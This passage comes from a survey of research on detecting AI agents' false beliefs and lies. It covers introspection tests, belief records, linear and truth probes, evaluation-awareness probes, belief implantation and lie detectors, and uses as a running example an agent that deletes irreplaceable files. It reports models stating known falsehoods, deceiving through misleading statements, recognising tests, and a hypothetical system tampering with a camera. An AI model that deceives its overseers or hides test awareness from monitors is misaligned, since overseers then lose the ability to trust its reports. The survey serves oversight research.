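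Scores have since risen for some models. Honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, range from about 42 to 96 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95 when it reasons before answering. The scores count every response that isn't a lie, including the 25 to 35 per cent of responses that are evasive or come from models with no clear belief, so a high score doesn't mean that a model nearly always says what it believes.

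Progress has not been steady. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4 per cent on the public examples, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier system card. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on this test than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt called for it. In its chain of thought, the model recognised that the claims were false, but judged them fairly harmless and went along with the request. The reasoning in these cases revealed a belief that the answer concealed. But the model may have been role-playing, as Gemini may have been in Smith and colleagues' tests.

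MASK is less informative about beliefs that an agent forms while working on a task. In 27 per cent of the private examples, the prompt supplies the relevant facts, and MASK skips the belief questions on the assumption that the model accepts those facts. An investigator can't assume this about an agent, because it may read the facts and explain them away.

### Reporting internal states

Several recent studies have tested whether models can report their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires such a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model also can't have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and it must represent the fact that it is in that state before saying so. An agent that always says "I relied on the file's documentation"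 may sometimes be right, but its answer doesn't depend on what it relied on.

To test this, Lindsey altered models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. For example, he recorded the difference between a model's activations for text in capital letters and for ordinary text. He then added that difference to the activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one that seemed related to loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. They often added details that Lindsey couldn't verify, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

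Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass such a test by noticing that something is unusual, without knowing that anyone has altered its activations. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections, often reported injections in these trials as well. The models couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart even when the researchers offered a separate answer for each. The researchers didn't test the models Lindsey used, so their results cast doubt on his interpretation but don't show that Claude would fail the same way.

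Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study that asked models to report on their own beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models false evidence against a fact they knew, such as evidence that Rome is the capital of France. They used the models' activations to measure how strongly each answer was represented, sorted the results into three levels, and had the models predict the level from examples. Llama 3 70B predicted the correct level 46 per cent of the time for the true answer and 54 per cent for the false one. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only the equivalent of "France" and "Rome", with no access to the evidence or the model's later processing. It scored 50 and 55 per cent, so the models could have done as well without examining their beliefs.

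A model may also fail to report information it contains. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them and asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a small classifier could identify the altered sentence from the activations 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance, at 11.1 per cent. The fully trained model was right 89.6 per cent of the time, but only 37.7 per cent when the researchers made the alteration at a slightly later stage of processing. The classifier beat chance even before the model had learned anything, which suggests that success on this task may depend on a simple trace in the activations, without requiring a general ability to introspect.

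*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a starker failure. A state representing pain was injected into a model, where it changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable in its activations. After training, the model could name the state perfectly. Without that training, questioning produced almost no reports beyond those in comparison runs, with one exception of 2.2 percentage points.

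Other results are more favourable. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and where it says the intervention occurred. A model can also predict its own behaviour better than other models can, though *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) notes a concern that a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. This evidence gives an investigator much more reason to trust an agent's answer about whether copies exist than its account of why it deleted the files.

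### Keeping a record of beliefs

Instead of questioning an agent afterwards, operators can require it to record its beliefs as it works. Before deleting anything, the storage agent might have to fill in a record like this:

| Belief | Confidence | Source | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 files have copies on another disk | 0.97 | Note beside the files, undated | Never |

A reader can see a problem here without knowing about the wiped disk, because the agent is about to do something irreversible based on an undated note it hasn't checked. A record also helps on long jobs, because it can preserve a "probably" that a summary of the earlier work would have dropped.

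The record will be wrong if the agent writes one thing and acts on another, or names a source it didn't use. It may also be incomplete, because an agent that never considers whether the files are irreplaceable won't record a belief about that. Unlike the agents that Dennis and colleagues verified, a language model can ignore its own list of beliefs. An investigator can test for this by changing the entry to "no copies exist" and seeing whether the agent still deletes the files.

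*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a more elaborate system for groups of agents that share messages and memory, where one agent's mistake can become another's evidence. The system stores each belief with its strength, uncertainty, vulnerability to manipulation and supporting evidence, along with the reliability of its source. The paper uses "belief" to mean a stored commitment that influences later actions, and doesn't claim that the record captures what the model really thinks.

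Changing a belief takes three steps. A language model first reads the new information and proposes a change. The system then checks where the evidence came from and whether several sources share the same origin, so that three copies of one note count as one piece of evidence. Finally, it accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it. The largest change it allows is

B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r),

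where Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the belief, r is the risk that someone is using pressure or repetition to influence the agent, and η sets the overall scale. All except η run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the storage agent starts with a belief strength of 0.5 that copies exist, and the note would raise it to 0.97. Let η = 1, u = 0.2 and r = 0. If the system rates the note's quality at 0.4, it allows a rise of only 0.32, to 0.82. That is below the 0.95 at which deletion becomes worthwhile, so the agent leaves the files alone. But if the system rates the note at 0.9 because a known administrator signed it, it allows a rise of up to 0.72, so the agent reaches 0.97 and deletes them. The note did come from the administrator, but it was out of date. Li and colleagues say that a source's truthfulness needs to be evaluated separately.

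They tested a prototype on a GPT-4o mini agent over four rounds of misleading information. Some attacks repeated one source under several names, and others strengthened a belief in small steps until it was stronger than the evidence justified.

| Protection | Unsafe updates accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| List of verified sources | 24 |
| Classifier trained to judge where information came from | 20 |
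| The proposed system, without its checks for shared origins and accumulated changes | 74 |
| The full system | 0 |

The full system also accepted all 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. These results show that tracking origins and history can stop attacks designed to exploit a lack of such tracking. They are weaker evidence about messier situations. In a simpler test of 400 attacks, a plain list of trusted tools did just as well as the proposed system. The researchers' other evidence includes simulations that illustrate the design but assume how beliefs spread, so they can't confirm that real agents behave that way. Their plan for monitoring how beliefs spread through whole populations of agents is still a proposal. The experiments measured which updates the system accepted, not whether the record matched the beliefs guiding the model.

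### Checking the record for contradictions

If an agent writes its beliefs down, a program can look for contradictions between them. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system that did this in a simple game. Three agents each delivered one resource (food, medicine or security) to the districts of a city. Before acting, an agent described the situation in ordinary language. The system translated this description into Answer Set Programming, a language of logical facts and rules, and the solver Clingo checked it for problems such as contradictions. When Clingo found a problem, the system searched for the smallest set of statements that caused it, and a language model explained the conflict to the agent. The agent had up to three attempts to produce a consistent description.

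The check prevented some logical errors, but vague wording made the translation less effective, and the overall results were mixed. GPT-4o kept the districts healthy with or without the belief check. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when it used the check and predicted what the other agents would do. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it only made predictions, and got worse when the researchers added the check. These models were old by March 2026, when the study appeared. The researchers left formal tests of statistical significance to future work. They showed that an agent can revise its stated beliefs in response to a solver, but their main measure was the health of the districts, so the results don't show how many false beliefs the solver removed.

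A solver can also approve a set of beliefs that is entirely consistent and partly false. The storage agent might record the following:

- The note describes all 80 files as duplicates of files on another disk.
- Everything in the note is true.
- Therefore, every file has a copy on the other disk.
- Deleting a file that has a copy loses no data.

These statements are consistent, and the conclusion that copies exist follows from the first two. They would pass the solver's check even though the other disk is empty.

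Suppose the agent then lists the contents of that disk and adds "the other disk is empty" to its record. The solver will report a contradiction, which proves that at least one statement is false but not which one. The agent still has to decide what to change. It could stop trusting the note, or it could conclude that it listed the wrong disk. Either revision would remove the contradiction, but if the agent rejects the listing, it will delete the only copies of the records.

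## Probing activations for what the agent represents

An agent's record of its beliefs contains only what the agent wrote, but a developer with access to the model can also examine its activations. If some pattern in them tracks whether the agent believes the files have copies, an investigator can read that pattern when the agent deletes the files, without asking the agent or relying on its honesty. The usual tool for this is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict one fact from another model's activations.

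### How a linear probe works

A language model's activations consist of a long list of numbers for each word-piece at each layer of its processing. The open model Qwen3.5-9B, for example, has 32 layers with a list of 4,096 numbers at each. Call one such list h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

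Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers could build a probe for the storage agent as follows.

1. Run the agent on several hundred invented folders and save h at the same point each time, such as just before it issues a command.
2. Label each case 1 if the files have copies elsewhere and 0 if they don't.
3. Adjust w and b until p is close to the labels.
4. Test the probe on new folders, preferably of a different sort. With thousands of weights and only hundreds of cases, a probe can fit its training cases by accident.
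5. Alter h along w while the agent is running, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Suppose h had only two numbers, and fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For one folder, h is (1.5, 0.5). Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and p is 0.88, so the probe indicates that copies exist. To carry out step 5, the researchers subtract 0.8w from h, which gives (−0.1, 1.3). Now w·h + b is −2 and p is 0.12. If the agent then leaves the files alone, the pattern probably contributed to its original decision to delete them. If it still deletes them, the probe may have found information in the model that doesn't influence this choice.

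Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Comparing the reading with the statement and the facts

To find a false belief, an investigator has to compare the probe's reading with ground truth. The storage agent's reading might be 0.97 for "copies exist", which would agree with its report of "duplicates removed". The investigator would discover the error only by checking the disk, which is empty.

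Comparing the reading with the agent's own statement tests whether the agent was sincere, not whether its belief is true. If the reading for "copies exist" is 0.05 and the agent writes that the files are duplicates, it may be lying. Most research on truth probes has focused on this comparison because the researchers wanted lie detectors. But the comparison can miss deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, so there may be no false statement to detect.

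### The board inside Othello-GPT

Much of the early evidence that networks represent the state of their world came from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to continue lists of legal moves without seeing a board or the rules. The researchers trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. Probes with an extra layer of processing recovered the board accurately, while linear probes did poorly. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

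The linear probes failed because they were trained to identify a disc's colour, whereas the model records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached 75 per cent accuracy, while those for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent. Adding a direction from the second set of probes to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner in the model's representation of the board. After such an edit, the model's predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors when judged by the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

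An investigator could make the same mistake with the storage agent. The agent might represent whether a file is safe to delete without separately representing whether a copy exists. A weak result from a probe for "copies exist" would then be little evidence of what the agent believed.

Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game, the model often computed the legal moves before it had correctly represented the whole board. They suspect that it uses simpler shortcuts when few squares are empty. Editing its representation of the board still changed its moves then, so it probably uses both the board and the shortcuts. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested larger language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and reported more direct evidence that models learn to represent the board from sequences of moves.

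### Belief states

The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board, so a player who reasons correctly can't be wrong about it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues studied a setting where the best available belief can be uncertain or wrong. They trained small networks on symbols generated by sources with hidden states.

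One of their examples is a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 1. That digit is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random one, so the observer should have a credence of 2/3 that a random digit comes next. If the next digit is 0, the observer should be evenly split between expecting the fixed 0 and expecting the fixed 1. The general rule for updating the credences after seeing symbol x is

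η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η lists the credences in the hidden states, and T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. The bottom line adds up the new values so that they can be rescaled to total 1. This is the same updating rule as in the first section, for an observer that only watches.

Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal observer's credences for every input, then used linear regression to predict them from a trained network's activations. For one source with three hidden states, a plot of all the credences an observer could reach forms a fractal. The predicted credences formed nearly the same shape, even when the researchers fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. The shape disappeared when they shuffled the credences among the inputs.

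The network also represented more information than its next prediction required. A second source had 36 distinct belief states, many of which led to the same prediction for the next symbol. Differences between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31 per cent for differences between the predictions.

The most useful part of this experiment for detecting false beliefs is its labels, which record the credence that the evidence supported in each case, not the source's actual state. A probe for the storage agent could use similar labels. A folder with an ordinary note saying "duplicates" would be labelled 0.97 whether or not the other disk was empty, so the probe could give a high reading for a false claim. But these labels assume that the agent weighs evidence correctly. If it explains evidence away, its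 belief will differ from the label, and the fitting procedure will treat the difference as noise.

Shai and colleagues' networks were trained only on these sources. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in six ordinary open models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Llama and Gemma 4. The researchers gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden sources, without further training. At the best layer, linear probes accounted for 83 to 99 per cent of the variation in the ideal credences. When they replaced the part of the activations that the probes read with the pattern for the correct belief, the models predicted about as well as before. Inserting the pattern for an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse.

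The models' activations often contained better information than their predictions used. On typical sources, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters, although probes could recover beliefs that depended on a longer history. Similarly, an agent's activations could contain evidence of the wiped disk that has little effect on its commands.

### Probing an agent as it acts

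*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of failure in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent moved through a text drawing of a maze with 39 open squares. It had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 attempts.

The researchers trained separate probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, then tested them on states not used in training. Before the agent began reasoning about its move, the key and door probes were right every time, and the position probe was right to within one square 95.5 per cent of the time. By the end of the reasoning, these figures had fallen to about 89 per cent for the key and door and 61 per cent for position.

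To see whether the agent's moves fitted its apparent beliefs, Okcu and colleagues also estimated from its choices how much it valued each state, g(s). If action a leads from state s to state T(s, a), the belief-action gap is

R = max E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))], taking the maximum over all actions a′.

E is the average over possible states, weighted by the probes' probabilities. R is 0 if the agent chose the best action according to its own beliefs and values. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the probes' readings became less precise. A gap of 0.29 remained in decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning. In three cases the researchers examined, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and still chose to walk into it.

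The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of the agent's moves in unfamiliar states before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing among the four directions. The agent could also see the whole maze at every step, so it had little chance to form a false belief. But the wall collisions are a clear warning that an agent can have the relevant fact and not act on it.

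The experiment also shows how much the timing of a probe can matter. The agent's preferred move usually settled about halfway through its reasoning. When its text stated a decision, the preference had typically settled 523 word-pieces earlier. Investigators who probe an agent only right before it acts may therefore miss the beliefs it had when it made its choice.

Okcu and colleagues had limited success changing the agent's moves by editing its activations, though giving it the reasoning from a different decision did redirect the agent. The activation patterns that are easiest to read may not determine what the agent does. Real tasks also involve many more facts than this maze. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses a separate probe for each fact about the state of a planning problem, which would be hard to do for a company's entire network.

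### Does the agent think it is in a test?

An agent that believes a real server is a simulation is wrong about a fact that affects everything else it does. Several groups have built probes for this belief. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes training data that include 203 direct yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated. The data also include questions about whether a given prompt is more likely to come from testing or from real use.

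*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) builds its probes from averages instead of fitting a formula. The researchers averaged a model's activations separately over the testing examples and the examples of real use, and used the difference between the two averages as w. They scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed in that direction. They chose the cut-off that gave the largest difference between the share of tests caught and the share of real prompts wrongly flagged.

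These probes often work to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared 200 prompts from real conversations with 200 from evaluations, and found a layer in every model where the probe's AUROC was above 0.7. The researchers also tried random probes and concluded that the signal was specific to test awareness. The signal was already present in models trained only to continue text, and it became clearer after developers trained them on example conversations.

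But these labels record where a prompt came from, which may differ from where the model thought it came from. Benchmark questions tend to differ from ordinary requests in style, and a probe could separate the two by style alone. Comparing the probe with random probes doesn't rule this out. An investigator would need the probe to indicate "test" when an agent is working on a real system that it believes is simulated. If the probe had learned to recognise real systems by their details, it would indicate "real" and miss the false belief.

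*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) attempts a harder task, predicting from the activations when a specially built model will produce a particular marker, so the labels come from the model's own behaviour. The best of ten trained probes had a median score of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions based on contrasts between testing and real use, like those in the earlier work, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them scored 0.931 on a single benchmark but had a median of 0.485, so testing it on that benchmark alone would have greatly overstated how well it worked. Given these results, a test-awareness probe is doubtful evidence about an agent in an unfamiliar setting.

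### Probes for truth

A general truth probe would be more convenient than a separate probe for each fact. Researchers could train it on statements whose truth they know, then apply it to the statement "these files have copies".

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which doesn't need labels. It uses pairs of opposite statements, such as x⁺ = "These files have copies" and x⁻ = "These files have no copies". CCS first adjusts the activations to remove the average difference between positive and negative statements. It then looks for a probe that minimises the average over all pairs of

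L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

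*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that the CCS loss always favours extreme answers. Even if the model's credence is 0.6, the probe gets a lower loss by outputting 0.99. At best, the probe can show which of two statements the model accepts. The storage agent would delete the files at a credence of 0.97 but not at 0.90, and a CCS probe couldn't distinguish the two.

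When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on simple sentences and their negations, the probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At the model's last layer, the average reading was 0.97 for positive sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half the sentences in each group were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, despite the adjustment meant to remove that signal.

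*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that this problem is general. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, a probe can answer 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The formula therefore can't favour a probe that tracks truth over one that tracks any other such property.

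This doesn't prove that training will find such a probe, so they ran experiments. They asked DeepMind's Chinchilla model whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly but did no better than chance on the reviews. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated her opinion, again chosen at random, and the probes learned her opinion. The note that misled the storage agent is also someone's opinion about the files, so a probe might detect the claim in the note without showing that the agent accepts it.

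Models can represent other people's beliefs separately from the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study of stories in which a character is wrong about where an object is. Linear probes could read both the character's belief and the actual location from the model's activations. An investigator who finds a representation of "copies exist" therefore has to establish that it represents the agent's own belief and not that of the note's author.

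Training with labels avoids some of these failures. But the method in the first section that failed on negated sentences was trained with labels. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some negated sentences to its training data, its accuracy on other negated sentences rose only to between 53 and 63 per cent. Later probes did better, including one by Bürger and colleagues that classified clear truths and falsehoods in Llama 3 8B with 94 per cent accuracy, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Even an accurate probe may be tracking something else that the true statements share, such as appearing in textbooks.

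### The quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes trained on labelled examples would still track the truth when a model gave false answers. They trained models to answer correctly if the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors if the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, the Bob version accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers made 96 such models, using 12 sets of questions.

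They trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name and then applied them to Bob's. To score the results, they used the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of one trained on the false answers in Bob's. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. In a harder version, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones.

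| Method | Gap recovered in the harder test |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 75% |
| Difference between average activations | 69% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | 68% |
| CCS, using Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, using all the questions | 15% |

With an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75 per cent of the gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. That is much better than the model's own answers but would still produce many mistakes. Middle layers worked best, because later ones depended more on which name was in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual ones. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Its training included no examples of Bob's errors, but it could only detect a difference,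 not identify the right answer.

### When the probe is right and the agent is wrong

A probe that tracks the truth despite what the model says is useful for catching lies, but it could fail to catch false beliefs. Suppose Bob's version of the model ran a shop's accounts and acted on its wrong sums. Under the working definition in the first section, it would believe those sums, because they guide its choices. A probe that gave the right sums would miss the error.

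Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem with someone who forecasts share prices using advice from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster makes good predictions by reversing whatever the uncle says. These predictions depend completely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests according to his own views.

The same thing could happen with the storage agent if its activations held two facts, n and d. Let n be 1 if a note describes the files as duplicates, and let d be 1 if the note is older than the last maintenance on the other disk. In the training folders, recent notes are right and old ones are wrong. A probe trained on the truth might learn w = (4, −6) and b = −1, and give these readings:

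| | n | d | w·h + b | Probe's reading for "copies exist" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent note | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 | Deletes the files |
| Old note | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0.05 | Deletes the files |

The agent trusts every note and ignores the date, so it destroys the only copies because of an old note. The probe's reading is 0.05 because the model had encoded the date without using it. An investigator might wrongly conclude from this reading that the agent knew there were no other copies. This mistake is most likely when the agent had the evidence in its context but failed to take it into account. If nothing in the context hinted that the disk had been wiped, the probe's reading could only reflect the note.

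Altering the activations might not expose the mistake. Moving them along w changes n as well as d, and the agent does use n, so it might stop deleting files, which would seem to confirm the probe. A replay test would be more informative. If the investigator changes only the date on the note, the probe's reading moves from 0.95 to 0.05 while the agent's behaviour stays the same, which suggests that the probe isn't measuring the belief that leads the agent to delete files.

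Levinstein and Herrmann also cite Harding's condition that a pattern of activations can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Researchers can easily neglect this condition because they usually judge a truth probe by how seldom it is wrong. To help detect false beliefs, a probe must be wrong whenever the agent is, so its training or testing must include cases where the agent's belief is false.

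### What people would think

In these experiments, the researchers knew the right labels because they had made up the questions or chosen settled facts. On harder questions, the people who supply the labels may be mistaken. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. One such sequence might let a robber take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the system would have to represent the tampering somehow.

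Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, which they call a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal processing to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases in which they are confident of the answer. The reporter could learn to do this in two ways:

- A **direct translator** takes what the predictor represents and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the reporter looks up where the diamond is.
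- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator both give the right answers in the simple cases, so training can't distinguish them. On the tampered video, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel any of the training cases, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. Adding cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would still work against plans too complex for people to follow.

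"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" addresses a model that knows more than its overseers. The storage agent knows less than the people who later inspect the disk, but a probe trained on its activations could still learn to report either the agent's belief or an auditor's conclusion. Suppose auditors label the training cases from transcripts alone. In a case with a convincing note, they will write "copies exist", and the probe may learn to predict what an auditor would conclude. It would then give that answer both for an agent that believed the note and for one that had inferred that the disk was empty. A direct translator, which reports what the model itself believes, would work for both kinds of model because it would report the model's errors as well as its knowledge.

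### Implanting beliefs

Researchers can train a model on false information so that they know which false beliefs to expect in it. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, had a language model write many varied documents that took a false claim for granted, then trained another model on them as though they were ordinary text. They counted a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaved as though the claim were true, and by that standard the method worked for all but the most implausible claims. For example, they trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that held false beliefs about baking cakes.

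Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. In most experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents about each false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this training with stating the claim in a system prompt and with editing specific weights. They examined whether the model applied the claim to related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it as true in its activations.

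A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Most document-trained models also kept their false beliefs when another model argued with them for four turns, or when a prompt told them they had just been trained on something false. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference. Models given the claim in a prompt used it in their work but often dropped it when challenged, and editing a model's weights to implant the claim worked poorly throughout.

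A standard truth probe did not detect the difference between the prompted and document-trained models. In both, it mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except with the most absurd claims. An agent may therefore abandon the claim "copies exist" as soon as someone questions it, even if a probe gives that claim a high reading.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test in Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts and collected 20 more facts they hadn't implanted. They trained probes specifically to tell the false facts from the true ones. Each time, they left one subject out of the training data and tested the probe on it.

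| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No, in all cases |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | No, in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
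| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Even when the probe could pick out a false fact, the model may still have believed it. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe partly relied on how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have detected traces of the training method instead of disbelief.

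Some models also behaved inconsistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. There may be no single answer to whether it believed the law, as Dennett would expect of a system whose behaviour supports contradictory beliefs. Implanting a fact can change other beliefs too. *what happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to track these effects and found that a 3-billion-parameter model changed beliefs that should have stayed the same, while an 8-billion-parameter model mostly kept them.

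Training puts implanted facts into the model's weights, whereas the storage agent picked up its false belief from a note during a single run. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to narrow this difference by training models to treat facts in a special section of the prompt as true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the models gave up these beliefs under repeated challenge more easily than beliefs learned from training on documents.

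In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and confirmed the models' hidden beliefs by reading their chains of thought. The detectors included two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers, and a language model that judged the chain of thought. When models were lying because a prompt told them to, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, both probes and the probability classifier did much worse. The judge still achieved 82 per cent accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

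## Translating activations into sentences

A probe for "copies exist" can't reveal that the storage agent deleted the files because it believed the whole server was a prop. Someone would have to think of that possibility and train another probe for it. Researchers have therefore built tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language, so an investigator can find a belief without guessing it first.

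The need for such tools grows as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses data and then tries to restore the original from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the compressed version is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026), and Chalnev independently developed a similar one.

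An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation, h, in place of one of the words in its prompt, and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ. Training works like this:

1. Give both parts a head start. Cut ordinary texts off at random points, record the model's activation at the last word-piece, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text so far. Train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.
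2. Take a new activation and have the verbaliser describe it.
3. Have the reconstructor estimate the activation from the description.
4. Reward the verbaliser if the estimate is close, and adjust the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with many more activations.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

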